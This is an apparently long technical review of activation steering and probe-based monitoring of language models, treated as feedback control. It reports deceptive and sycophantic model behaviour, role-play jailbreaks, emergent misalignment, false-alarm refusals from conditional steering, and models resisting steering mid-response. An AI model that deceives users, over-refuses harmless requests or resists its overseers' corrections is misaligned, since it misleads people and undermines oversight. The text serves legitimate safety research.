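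A-LQR's experiments with arbitrary concepts show the same lack of calibration, with one setpoint rule producing very different amounts of behavior for two concepts. Steering Llama 3 8B toward football and church at once, with λ = 1 for both, put football into 61% of stories and church into 18%. Both rose steadily, reaching 90% and 62% at λ = 2.5.

The evidence that these controllers change behavior therefore comes from the output tests, and for toxicity it is fairly strong. A-LQR reduced toxicity on every model tried and on a second set of prompts. But the continuations were at most 100 tokens long, and no experiment with PID Steering, A-LQR or LiSeCo measured sycophancy, for which the link between projection and behavior could be weaker.

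## Whether reading the internals tells a controller enough

Engineers usually can't measure the whole state of a furnace or an aircraft, so they estimate part of it. Developers can record every activation in a language model, so there may seem to be nothing left to estimate.

The state is indeed visible, but a controller needs something else. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, describes a steering loop in roughly these terms:

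z = φ(x), ẑ = O(y), u = K(ẑ, r)

Let x be the activations, z the quantity to regulate, y the measurements, ẑ the observer's estimate of z, r the setpoint and u the push. A developer who records x exactly still doesn't know φ, the function that maps x to z, where z might be the chance that a reply will flatter the user. A probe is a guess at φ, fitted to examples. Even the true φ could give only a probability, because the reply also depends on tokens the model hasn't sampled yet.

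### Recovering a state from partial readings

The position-and-speed system that illustrated reachable sets also shows what measurements can recover. At each step the speed x₂ adds to the position x₁, so A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Suppose nobody pushes and we read only the position. The first two readings are

y(0) = x₁(0) and y(1) = x₁(0) + x₂(0)

and their difference is the speed. Readings of 3 and 4 mean that the system started at (3, 1). If we read only the speed, every reading is 1, whether the position started at 3 or at 3,000. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the position never affects the speed.

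The general test is similar to the one for controllability. If C is the row vector that picks out the reading, the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ must span the whole space. Reading the position gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), which span the plane, while reading the speed gives (0, 1) twice, which does not.

A system can pass this test and still be hard to read. If the position changes by only a hundredth of the speed between readings, we have to multiply the difference between readings by 100 to get the speed, so an error of 0.1 in each reading can put the speed off by 20. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026) checks for this with the singular values of the stacked rows, where a value near zero marks a direction that measurements can't recover. The check is definitive for linear systems but only approximate for nonlinear ones, where it relies on a linear approximation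 around each state.

A linear readout of a language model's activations can miss part of the available information about a hidden variable. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary text while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions, with a switch every 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and fitted a linear readout to its activations. The readout identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal observer with the switching rule and the steered model's exact token probabilities reached 76.2%. Even the ideal observer couldn't always identify the direction from the text, and the linear readout missed some of the information the text contained. The steering was deliberately faint, so a more prominent variable might be easier to read.

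### Designing the observer and the controller separately

If a controller has to act on an estimate, one might expect its mistakes and the observer's to feed each other. In linear systems they don't, and the position-and-speed example shows why. Let the observer run its own copy of the system and correct it with each position reading:

x̂(t+1) = A·x̂(t) + b·u(t) + L·(y(t) − x̂₁(t))

With L = (2, 1), the observer removes any initial error in two steps. The rule u = −x̂₁ − 2x̂₂ brings the system to rest at zero in two steps if the estimate is right. The table shows the observer and the rule used together, starting from a true state of (3, 1) and an estimate of (0, 0).

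| Step | True state | Estimate | Push on the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (4, 1) | (6, 3) | −12 |
| 2 | (5, −11) | (5, −11) | 17 |
| 3 | (−6, 6) | (−6, 6) | −6 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The push of −12 is badly wrong, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimate. The same term b·u enters the true state and the observer's copy, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other, and the estimation error shrinks at the same rate whatever the controller does. An engineer can therefore design the observer as if there were no controller and the controller as if the state were visible, then connect the two. This is called the separation principle. If the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, as in LQR, the best observer and the best controller, designed separately, are also the best combination.

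The cancellation requires the observer's copy of the system to respond to a push exactly as the real system does. In a nonlinear system, the response depends on the state, which the observer may have wrong, so an observer and a controller that each work well alone can fail when combined. For example, suppose a push of u raises some quantity by u in one region and by u/2 in another. An observer that mistakes one region for the other is off by u/2 after the push, and a harder push makes the error larger.

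Researchers usually fit probes to unsteered activations, without accounting for how steering changes them. Mishra and colleagues found that steered activations can lie far from any they could produce with prompts of the same length, so a controller may be applying its probe to activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

### How observer errors enter the loop

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, works out what happens when a controller keeps pushing along one direction, each time by K times the error its observer reports. Let g_E be the rise in the observer's estimate per unit of push, and g_T the rise in the true quantity. For linear readouts, the true error after T steps is

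e_T = p^T·ê₀ − m₀ − ρ·(1 − p^T)·ê₀

where ê₀ is the error the observer reports at the start, p = 1 − K·g_E is the factor by which the reported error shrinks at each step, m₀ is the true value minus the estimate at the start, and ρ = (g_T − g_E)/g_E is the mismatch in response.

Suppose the observer's estimate is correct at first, and both it and the true quantity are one unit below the target. Each unit of push raises the estimate by 1 but the true quantity by only 0.5, and the gain K is 0.5. After ten steps, the estimated error is 0.001, but the true error is still 0.50. Integral action can't correct this, because it sums the same estimated errors.

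The formula also shows which of an observer's errors are harmless. If a controller can move only the first two of three coordinates, a wrong weight on the third adds nothing to the initial error. An observer that is inaccurate in general can therefore be accurate enough for a particular controller.

Erramilli tested the formula on small transformers, where each push passed through nonlinear layers. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors. Predictions that used only the starting mismatch m₀ were off by nearly five times as much, so the response to a push mattered too. The true quantity was known in this test, but for flattery, nobody can measure g_T without letting the model write and then scoring the text.

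In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli varied only the observer. The experiment used two hidden Markov models, processes in which a hidden state switches at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the exact probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Erramilli trained a small transformer on symbols from both processes. The goal was to control the transformer's estimate of one hidden state without changing its estimate of the other.

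One experiment compared ten observers in the same loop, with the transformer, controller, steering direction and target held fixed. The observers included the exact posterior, a linear probe, noisy estimates and a rule that used only the latest symbol. The rank correlation between observer error and control error was 0.95. Since only the observer changed, worse estimates must have caused the worse control, but a rank correlation doesn't show how much a given estimation error worsens control.

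Steering with the probe's estimate sometimes worked slightly better than steering with the exact posterior. The posterior is what an ideal reasoner would believe, but the controller changes the transformer's own version of that belief, which can differ a little. An estimate that matches the transformer's version is therefore more useful for control. For example, if the ideal value is 2.0, the transformer's value is 1.8 and the target is 3, a controller that uses the posterior adds 1 and stops at 2.8, while one that uses the probe's reading of 1.8 adds 1.2 and reaches 3.

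Another test deliberately added half of the unrelated belief to both the estimate and the steering direction. Mean squared error on the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, compared with 3.56 for a clean observer and direction. The mixed version therefore achieved 94% of the clean version's improvement on the target, but movement of the unrelated belief rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Because the test changed the observer and the direction together, it can't show which caused the side effect. All these results come from a small synthetic model with a known right answer, so they show that observer error can spoil control, but not how much it does so for a behavior such as sycophancy.

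### Predicting a behavior, changing it and using it

A probe that predicts a behavior, a direction that changes it and a quantity the model uses in its later computation can be three different things. Two numbers are enough to separate prediction from change. Suppose a model stores a concept s and an unrelated property n in the activation

h = (s + n, n)

The probe w = (1, −1) reads s perfectly, since w·h = s. But adding w to the activation raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1. To change s alone, we have to add (1, 0), which would make a poor probe because its reading mixes s with n. The probe needs its second coordinate to subtract n from the reading, but that coordinate also lowers n when we steer with the probe. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues more generally that a probe is a rule for reading activations, not a displacement, and proposes a way to convert a probe into a displacement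 that has little effect on other concepts.

If n is equally common in examples with and without the concept, the difference in means points along (1, 0). This may be part of the reason difference-in-means directions often steer better than probes. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared the two on 50 concepts in four models and found that the model's output was 26% more sensitive to movement along difference-in-means directions. They split the first-order effect of a push v into three factors:

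change in concept ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a change in activation into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The factor σ(Jv), called capacity, is small if later layers barely respond to the push. The factor σ(r), called responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.01 when q is 0.0001, so a concept that hardly fits the context is hard to promote. The correlation, called alignment, is negative if the push favors the wrong tokens.

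Tests on 16,000 passages confirmed that capacity, responsiveness and alignment each matter. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. A probe's reading contains no information about these factors, so a model can respond very differently to the same push on two prompts that give the same reading. This difference is the response mismatch in Erramilli's formula.

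Shafran and Geva also narrowed the gap by restricting each probe to the 128 directions to which later layers were most sensitive. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering scores rose by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma). An ordinary probe evidently relies on many directions that help it predict but have little effect when used for steering. The best direction for a concept still changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for one concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

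Removing a quantity from a model's internals gives evidence of whether the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to give deceptive true-or-false answers to factual questions and broke a truth probe down into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the features that ranked high on both lists.

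So the probe read some features that the model also used and others that mattered much less to the answer. The division isn't sharp, since the flip rates were 12.2% and 8.5% on statements held out from the ranking. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from true to false and 4 from false to true.

Steering can also fail to correct errors even when the model uses the information that a probe reads. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a linear readout could detect a model's errors on medical questions. Erasing the relevant direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which suggests that the model was using it, but pushing along a fixed direction did not correct the errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in small tests,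 a probe could predict whether an answer would be correct, but none of seven ways to choose a steering direction consistently improved the answers.

The function vectors that Shih and colleagues studied do the opposite, changing the answer without recreating the model's natural state. Shih and colleagues also edited a stored bit directly, which comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In the version based on the symmetries of a square, when the model wrote its own running trace, it followed the edited value about 86% of the time at each of the next three states.

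### Predicting whether a push will work

An observer could estimate whether the current steering is succeeding, rather than estimate the behavior itself. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. Another model labeled each reply as steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. They trained a classifier to predict a reply's label from its first six tokens.

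The classifier compares two passes over the same tokens, one with the steering vector and one without. At tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, and at layers from the steered one to 15 layers later, it receives four measurements:

- the cosine between the steered activation and the steering direction
- the distance between the steered and unsteered activations
- the cosine between those two activations
- the cosine between the change in activation and the steering direction

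Other features track how these measurements change from token to token, and the rest are the vector's length and strength. The first two tokens accounted for more than three quarters of the features' total importance. The direction the activation had shifted was more informative than the distance.

Fan and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the classifier's scores on the three labels. A label's score is high only if the classifier finds most cases of that label and is usually right when it assigns the label. For difference-in-means steering, macro-F1 was about 0.8 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. For steering with probe directions, it was between 0.65 and 0.69 on new concepts.

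The classifier caught 87% to 93% of replies that were steered too strongly, so a controller could use it to decide when to reduce the strength. But it misclassified 20% to 37% of successful replies as weakly steered. A controller that raised the strength after every such prediction would steer many successful replies harder and make some of them incoherent. The training data also contain only replies steered at a constant strength, so the predictions may not hold when a controller changes the strength mid-reply.

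The classifier's mistakes matter less when it is used to choose a strength in advance. Fan and colleagues ranked the candidate strengths by predicted success, generated full replies for up to 20 of them and stopped at the first that a judge accepted. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The judge can catch the classifier's mistakes before a strength is chosen, a check that a controller acting during a reply doesn't have.

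### Readings that fail after steering or in new conditions

If a controller steers along a probe's own direction, the probe's reading at that layer must change whether or not the model's behavior does, so the reading can't confirm that the steering worked. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at a single layer raised the probe reading there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model behaved as before. Steering over a range of layers carried the change through to the output. A probe at a later layer is therefore a better check than one at the steered layer.

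A controller that reads a later layer needs a probe trained on that layer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on early layers to tell a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones, then applied them to late layers. The probes were wrong there about 86% of the time on both a Llama and a Gemma model. An error rate that far above 50% means their readings had mostly reversed, so a feedback controller that used them would push the model away from its target.

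Probes can fail on new kinds of input even without steering. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies observers in robot policies, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe works on data like its training data, from strong decodability, where it still works after deliberate changes to the input. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) reduced activations to a few directions along which contrasting personas differ, then trained probes for deception and sycophancy on those directions. Across ten datasets, these probes generalized better than probes trained on raw activations.

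Long inputs are also difficult for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) introduces a probe design that is more accurate on long prompts than earlier ones, and combines probes with a language model that checks some of the requests. The combination missed fewer harmful requests than the language model alone, while using that model less than 10% of the time. Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes against cyberattack misuse. Good monitoring is therefore possible, but a controller also needs the magnitude of the reading to be accurate, whereas a monitor only has to sort requests.

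A probe can still rank requests correctly after its scores have shifted. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them to later models derived from them. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as reliably as before, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. But a decision threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but in a feedback controller that amount is the starting mismatch m₀, which further steering cannot remove. A rule that steers toward refusal whenever such a probe's score crosses its threshold would also steer the model toward refusing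 those harmless requests.

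## Steering only when a measured condition holds

Conditional steering is meant to leave alone inputs that need no correction. It measures the model's activations and uses a threshold to decide whether to steer. Some methods measure the prompt once, then turn steering on or off for the whole reply. Others measure at every token and may also adjust the steering strength.

### Checking the prompt once

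Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests without refusing everything else. Their method, known as CAST, uses two directions. The behavior vector v is an ordinary steering direction for refusal, and the condition vector c helps tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The rule is

h′ = h + f·αv

where f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To test the condition, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the activation h and its own projection onto c, and compares the result with a threshold θ. Apart from a small nonlinear adjustment, this similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. It therefore measures how closely the activation lines up with c but ignores which way along c it points.

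To find c, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They set c to the direction along which the activations of the combined set varied most. They then searched for the rule that best separated the two groups, varying the layer, the threshold and whether the similarity had to be above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the resulting rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for this model and between 0.4 and 0.6 for another, Zephyr, so each model needs its own search.

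CAST checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST steers every token of the reply. Engineers call this feedforward control, because the controller responds to a measured disturbance, here the user's request, without checking the result. If a prompt that looks harmless leads to a harmful reply, CAST doesn't intervene.

The table shows how often seven models refused 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, in percent.

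| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
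| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The condition removed nearly all of the unwanted refusals and kept most of the wanted ones. These figures also allow a rough estimate of the sensor's errors. Let q be the share of harmful prompts that the condition misses. Suppose a model refuses missed prompts at its unsteered rate and the others at its always-steered rate. For Hermes 2 Pro this gives

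83.3 = 98.0·(1 − q) + 19.3·q

so q is about 0.19. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Across the first six models, the condition missed an estimated 17% to 24% of harmful prompts and fired on 0.6% to 7% of harmless ones. The estimate fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused more harmful prompts under CAST than under constant steering.

A low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 requests the condition for Hermes 2 Pro would catch about 81 of the 100 harmful ones and fire on about 1,500 harmless ones. The harmless test prompts were also easy to recognize as harmless. One, for example, was a request to name two countries that use the euro. Requests that merely sound harmful would probably cause more false alarms, as they did for the probes transferred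 to distilled models.

Developers can combine conditions into rules, such as "refuse a prompt if it contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion." They can also reverse a condition so that the model refuses everything outside one subject. This worked even for kinds of requests absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware, and it worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others. Rules that added refusals in some categories tended to work less well when other rules removed refusals in other categories.

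### Checking every token

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, check each token and push only those that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Their sensor is a linear classifier trained on 50 scenarios to tell, for example, honest replies from dishonest ones. Let v be the classifier's direction scaled to length one, ρ = v·h a token's projection onto it, and m the projection at which the classifier is undecided. Tokens with ρ ≥ m stay as they are. For the rest, the paper offers two rules:

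steer-to-target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)·v, where s = μ⁺ + α·σ⁺

steer-to-mirror: h′ = h + 2α·(m − ρ)·v

Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of honest replies. The first rule moves every token below the boundary to the same target s. The second, with α = 1, moves a token across the boundary to a point equally far from it.

Activation capping, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced, makes a smaller correction:

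h′ = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the projection v·h is at or above the threshold τ, the rule changes nothing. If it is below, the rule adds (τ − v·h)·v. Lambert (2026) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the new projection is then exactly τ, provided v has length one. LiSeCo has the same form, since it adds just enough to bring a probe's reading to its limit.

Suppose a token has a projection of −2, the threshold is 0 and the target is 3. Target steering adds 5 to the projection, full mirroring adds 4 and capping adds 2. None of the three changes a token whose projection is 1, whereas fixed steering adds the same amount to every token. The table gives the projections after steering.

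| Projection before | Fixed push of 4 | Target | Full mirror | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ most for tokens just below the threshold. Target steering pushes a token with a projection of −0.1 by 3.1 but does nothing to one at 0.1, so a small sensor error can cause a large push or prevent one. With mirroring and capping, the push shrinks to zero as the projection approaches the threshold, so a small error there has little effect.

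The strengths that worked best in practice were far larger than in this example. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues used α = 4 for mirroring, which would move the token at −2 to 14. For target steering they used α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. The target is less unusual for a single token than this figure suggests, because σ⁺ comes from averages over whole replies, which vary less than tokens do. Still, at these strengths both rules can push a token past its normal range. Mirroring with α = 4 also amounts to proportional control with a gain of 8, which would be unstable if repeated from layer to layer. The error can't build up here because the rule acts at one layer and ignores tokens above the boundary.

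### Honesty and compassion in single replies

Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could counteract malicious instructions. In the honesty scenarios, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and that it should deflect questions about it. The affected user then asked about the mistake. In the compassion scenarios, the system prompt told the model to be dismissive toward distressed users. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and, separately, for coherence. The coherence scores appear in brackets.

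| Instructions and steering | Honesty, Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty, Qwen3.6 27B | Compassion, Llama 3.3 70B | Compassion, Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, unsteered | 93 (95) | 94 (95) | 81 (94) | 83 (95) |
| Malicious, unsteered | 24 (94) | 31 (94) | 25 (88) | 20 (91) |
| Malicious, fixed | 75 (89) | 80 (93) | 78 (87) | 71 (95) |
| Malicious, target | 77 (87) | 66 (92) | 75 (91) | 77 (95) |
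| Malicious, mirror | 62 (89) | 54 (93) | 71 (95) | 78 (95) |

All three methods helped, but steering only when a condition held didn't restore more honesty than fixed steering. Fixed steering recovered about three quarters of the lost honesty on both models, while mirroring recovered 55% on Llama and 37% on Qwen. For compassion, the conditional rules did slightly worse than fixed steering on Llama and slightly better on Qwen.

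Much of the effect came from steering the model while it read the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply's tokens, Llama's honesty score reached 42 with either conditional rule, compared with 77 and 62 when they also steered the prompt. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, these scores are weaker evidence of whether the rules can correct a reply that starts to go wrong partway through.

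### Side effects on ordinary questions

Applying steering only when a condition holds should help most on inputs that need no correction. To check this, Herbster and colleagues gave the models general tests with the steering left on. Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. Compassion steering lowered the score by about 7 points with the fixed rule, 4 with the target rule, and 0.1 with mirroring.

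The result was different for honesty steering on Llama, where the target rule lowered accuracy by about 16 points, to 65.8%, compared with losses of about 13 points for fixed steering and 3 for mirroring. This happened because the classifier had learned to separate honest replies from dishonest ones, and nothing in its training determined where neutral text should fall. On Llama, tokens from ordinary questions had projections near or below the boundary, so the condition often held for text that wasn't dishonest. The target rule then moved all the tokens below the boundary to a distant target. Mirroring also steered these tokens unnecessarily, but it moved those near the boundary only slightly. This problem didn't arise on Qwen, where target steering lost only about 0.6 points under honesty steering.

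A third experiment, on toxicity, gives the clearest evidence for the condition, because Herbster and colleagues had not developed their methods on it. The malicious prompt told the model to insult people. On Llama, steering raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0 with the fixed rule, 83.1 with the target rule and 79.0 with mirroring. A judge also compared steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, where a 50% win rate means no loss of quality. At the strength that gave the 85.0 score, the fixed rule won only 6%. Across all the strengths tested, the target rule won 44% to 51% and mirroring won 49% to 53%. The comparisons used a layer three above the one used for the toxicity scores, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

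Checking the condition adds almost no time. Llama took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering, 60.8 with the target rule and 61.3 with mirroring, and these differences are no larger than measurement noise. A-LQR slowed generation noticeably.

A condition can also apply to individual coordinates of an activation. Fereidouni and Sajjad (2026), in *GAPS*, point out that methods such as CAST choose when to steer but then add the full vector to every coordinate. GAPS leaves out coordinates whose values don't reliably distinguish text with the unwanted concept from text without it. It steers each remaining coordinate only when its current value is more typical of text with the concept. On Gemma 3 4B, with the loss of capability held fixed, the conditional method DSAS lowered toxicity from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS lowered it to 0.48%.

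### Honesty under pressure and after harmful training

Herbster and colleagues also tested their honesty direction on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether pressure makes a model contradict beliefs it otherwise states, using the same layer and strengths as in the earlier experiments. On Llama, the share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule and 75.5% with mirroring. Fixed steering reached 77.1%, so the condition added little or nothing to the gain from the direction. On Qwen, the score rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%, with fixed steering slightly ahead. Gains on Llama were largest for questions about known or supplied facts and smaller for questions about statistics.

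The researchers also tested steering on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. They trained Llama on risky financial data and steered it with the honesty direction they had extracted before this training.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Honest answers on MASK (%) | Misaligned answers (%) | Mean alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
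| Before the harmful training | 56.3 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| After it, unsteered | 46.2 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| After it, target steering | 79.4 | 24.2 | 60.9 |
| After it, mirror steering | 74.6 | 20.8 | 60.6 |

Steering made the model more honest than it was originally, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained. Both rules correct only the projection onto the honesty direction, but the harmful training had evidently changed other things too, and an honest model can still give terrible advice.

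Herbster and colleagues conclude that the harmful training did not rotate the honesty direction, but their test shows only that steering along the old direction still works. It could still work if the direction had rotated. After a 35° rotation, for example, a push along the old direction would move the activation 82% as far along the new direction as an equal push along the new one.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

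Lu and colleagues applied capping to a broader quantity, how close a model stays to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They asked models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and averaged the activations for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation during normal replies minus the average over the roles. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual character, and capping keeps the projection from falling too low.

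To choose the threshold, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections from 912,000 replies, some in the models' normal character and some in other roles. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capability, and it was close to the average projection of the models' normal replies. A sizable share of ordinary activations must therefore fall below the threshold and be steered, though usually only slightly.

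Capping had to cover several neighboring layers to have a useful effect. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. As with LiSeCo, the guarantee at one layer doesn't carry over to later ones.

The main safety test used 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a harmful role to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At those starting rates, this reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of attacks successful. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the setting may perform slightly worse on new prompts. They also used capping against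 persona drift, a gradual loss of the assistant character over long conversations.

### What the sensor can't distinguish

The Assistant Axis measures distance from the model's usual character, which isn't the same as harmfulness. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one message and asked a harmful question in the next. The projection onto the axis during the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second message, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The errors were mostly false alarms, since activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harm but many of those far from it were also harmless.

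Suppose each role has two coordinates, its projection onto the Assistant Axis and some other property that separates angels from demons. If the angel is at (−2, 5) and the demon at (−2, −5), capping with a threshold of 0 moves them to (0, 5) and (0, −5). Both move by the same amount, so they remain just as different from each other. Capping can still prevent harm by making the model less committed to any role, but it also restrains harmless roles. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight direction captures everything about the assistant character.

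A threshold can also be wrong for inputs unlike those used to set it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. They compared the average activation during normal replies in each language with the cap that Lu and colleagues had set using English, and only the English average was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would push the model even when it was behaving normally, and the push would generally be largest in languages with little text on the web.

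The axes also differed between languages. Their cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. But the choice of axis made little difference to behavior when Yoo and colleagues used ordinary additive steering on harmful role-play prompts in nine languages. Pushing away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing along the English axis. Strong pushes toward the assistant reduced harmful help by similar amounts with either axis.

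The English threshold may therefore be a bigger problem for capping than the English direction. A separate threshold for each language would remove the constant offset, but the controller would have to identify the language first. Yoo and colleagues compared average activations with the cap but did not test capped replies in other languages. The extra push might make those replies worse, or it might make them safer, since models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training text.

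## How steering holds up over long responses and conversations

Most of the experiments so far scored single replies, and many were short. In a longer text, every token the model writes under steering becomes context for later tokens. The effect can then grow or fade, or the model can correct for it. In a conversation, each user message can also push the model toward or away from the steered behavior.

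### How a push carries forward

Steering affects later tokens both through the words the model writes, which appear in the transcript, and through the stored activations of the steered tokens, which don't.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates the effect of the words from the effect of the stored activations. The researchers steered models along a direction for positive or negative feeling while the models dealt with one of two "zones", then had them choose between the zones. To isolate the effect of the words, they rebuilt the stored activations by running the same text through the model without steering. They also rebuilt them with the steering reversed. Negative steering during the rebuild could turn the model against a zone even when its own text had described that zone more positively, so identical transcripts can lead to opposite choices.

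A simple equation shows how the same push can lead to different outcomes. Let x(t) be the total shift in the context at step t, u the amount each new push adds, and a the fraction of the existing shift that carries over to the next step:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u

The table compares a push of 1 at every step with a single push at the first step.

| Carry-over a | Shift over five steps, pushing at each | Long-run shift | Shift at step five after one push |
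|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1, 0.50, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.50, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.90, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.10, 3.31, 4.64, 6.11 | No limit | 1.46 |

With a = 0.9, a steering strength that looks right at the first step ends up ten times too large. A negative a means the model counteracts the steering.

Ordinary conversations seem to have a carry-over below 1. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied how far unsteered models stray from their goals over many turns, using rewriting tasks and a benchmark of realistic conversations. The drift leveled off, and reminding the model of its goal lowered that level.

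### Models that restart mid-response

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model sometimes corrects the effect of steering while the steering is still on. They gave 38 "explain how" prompts to five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. For each response, they picked a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the prompt and added its direction at every generated token. Another model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model openly started over, and scored each attempt out of 100 for relevance. The researchers set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged 30, compared with about 90 without steering.

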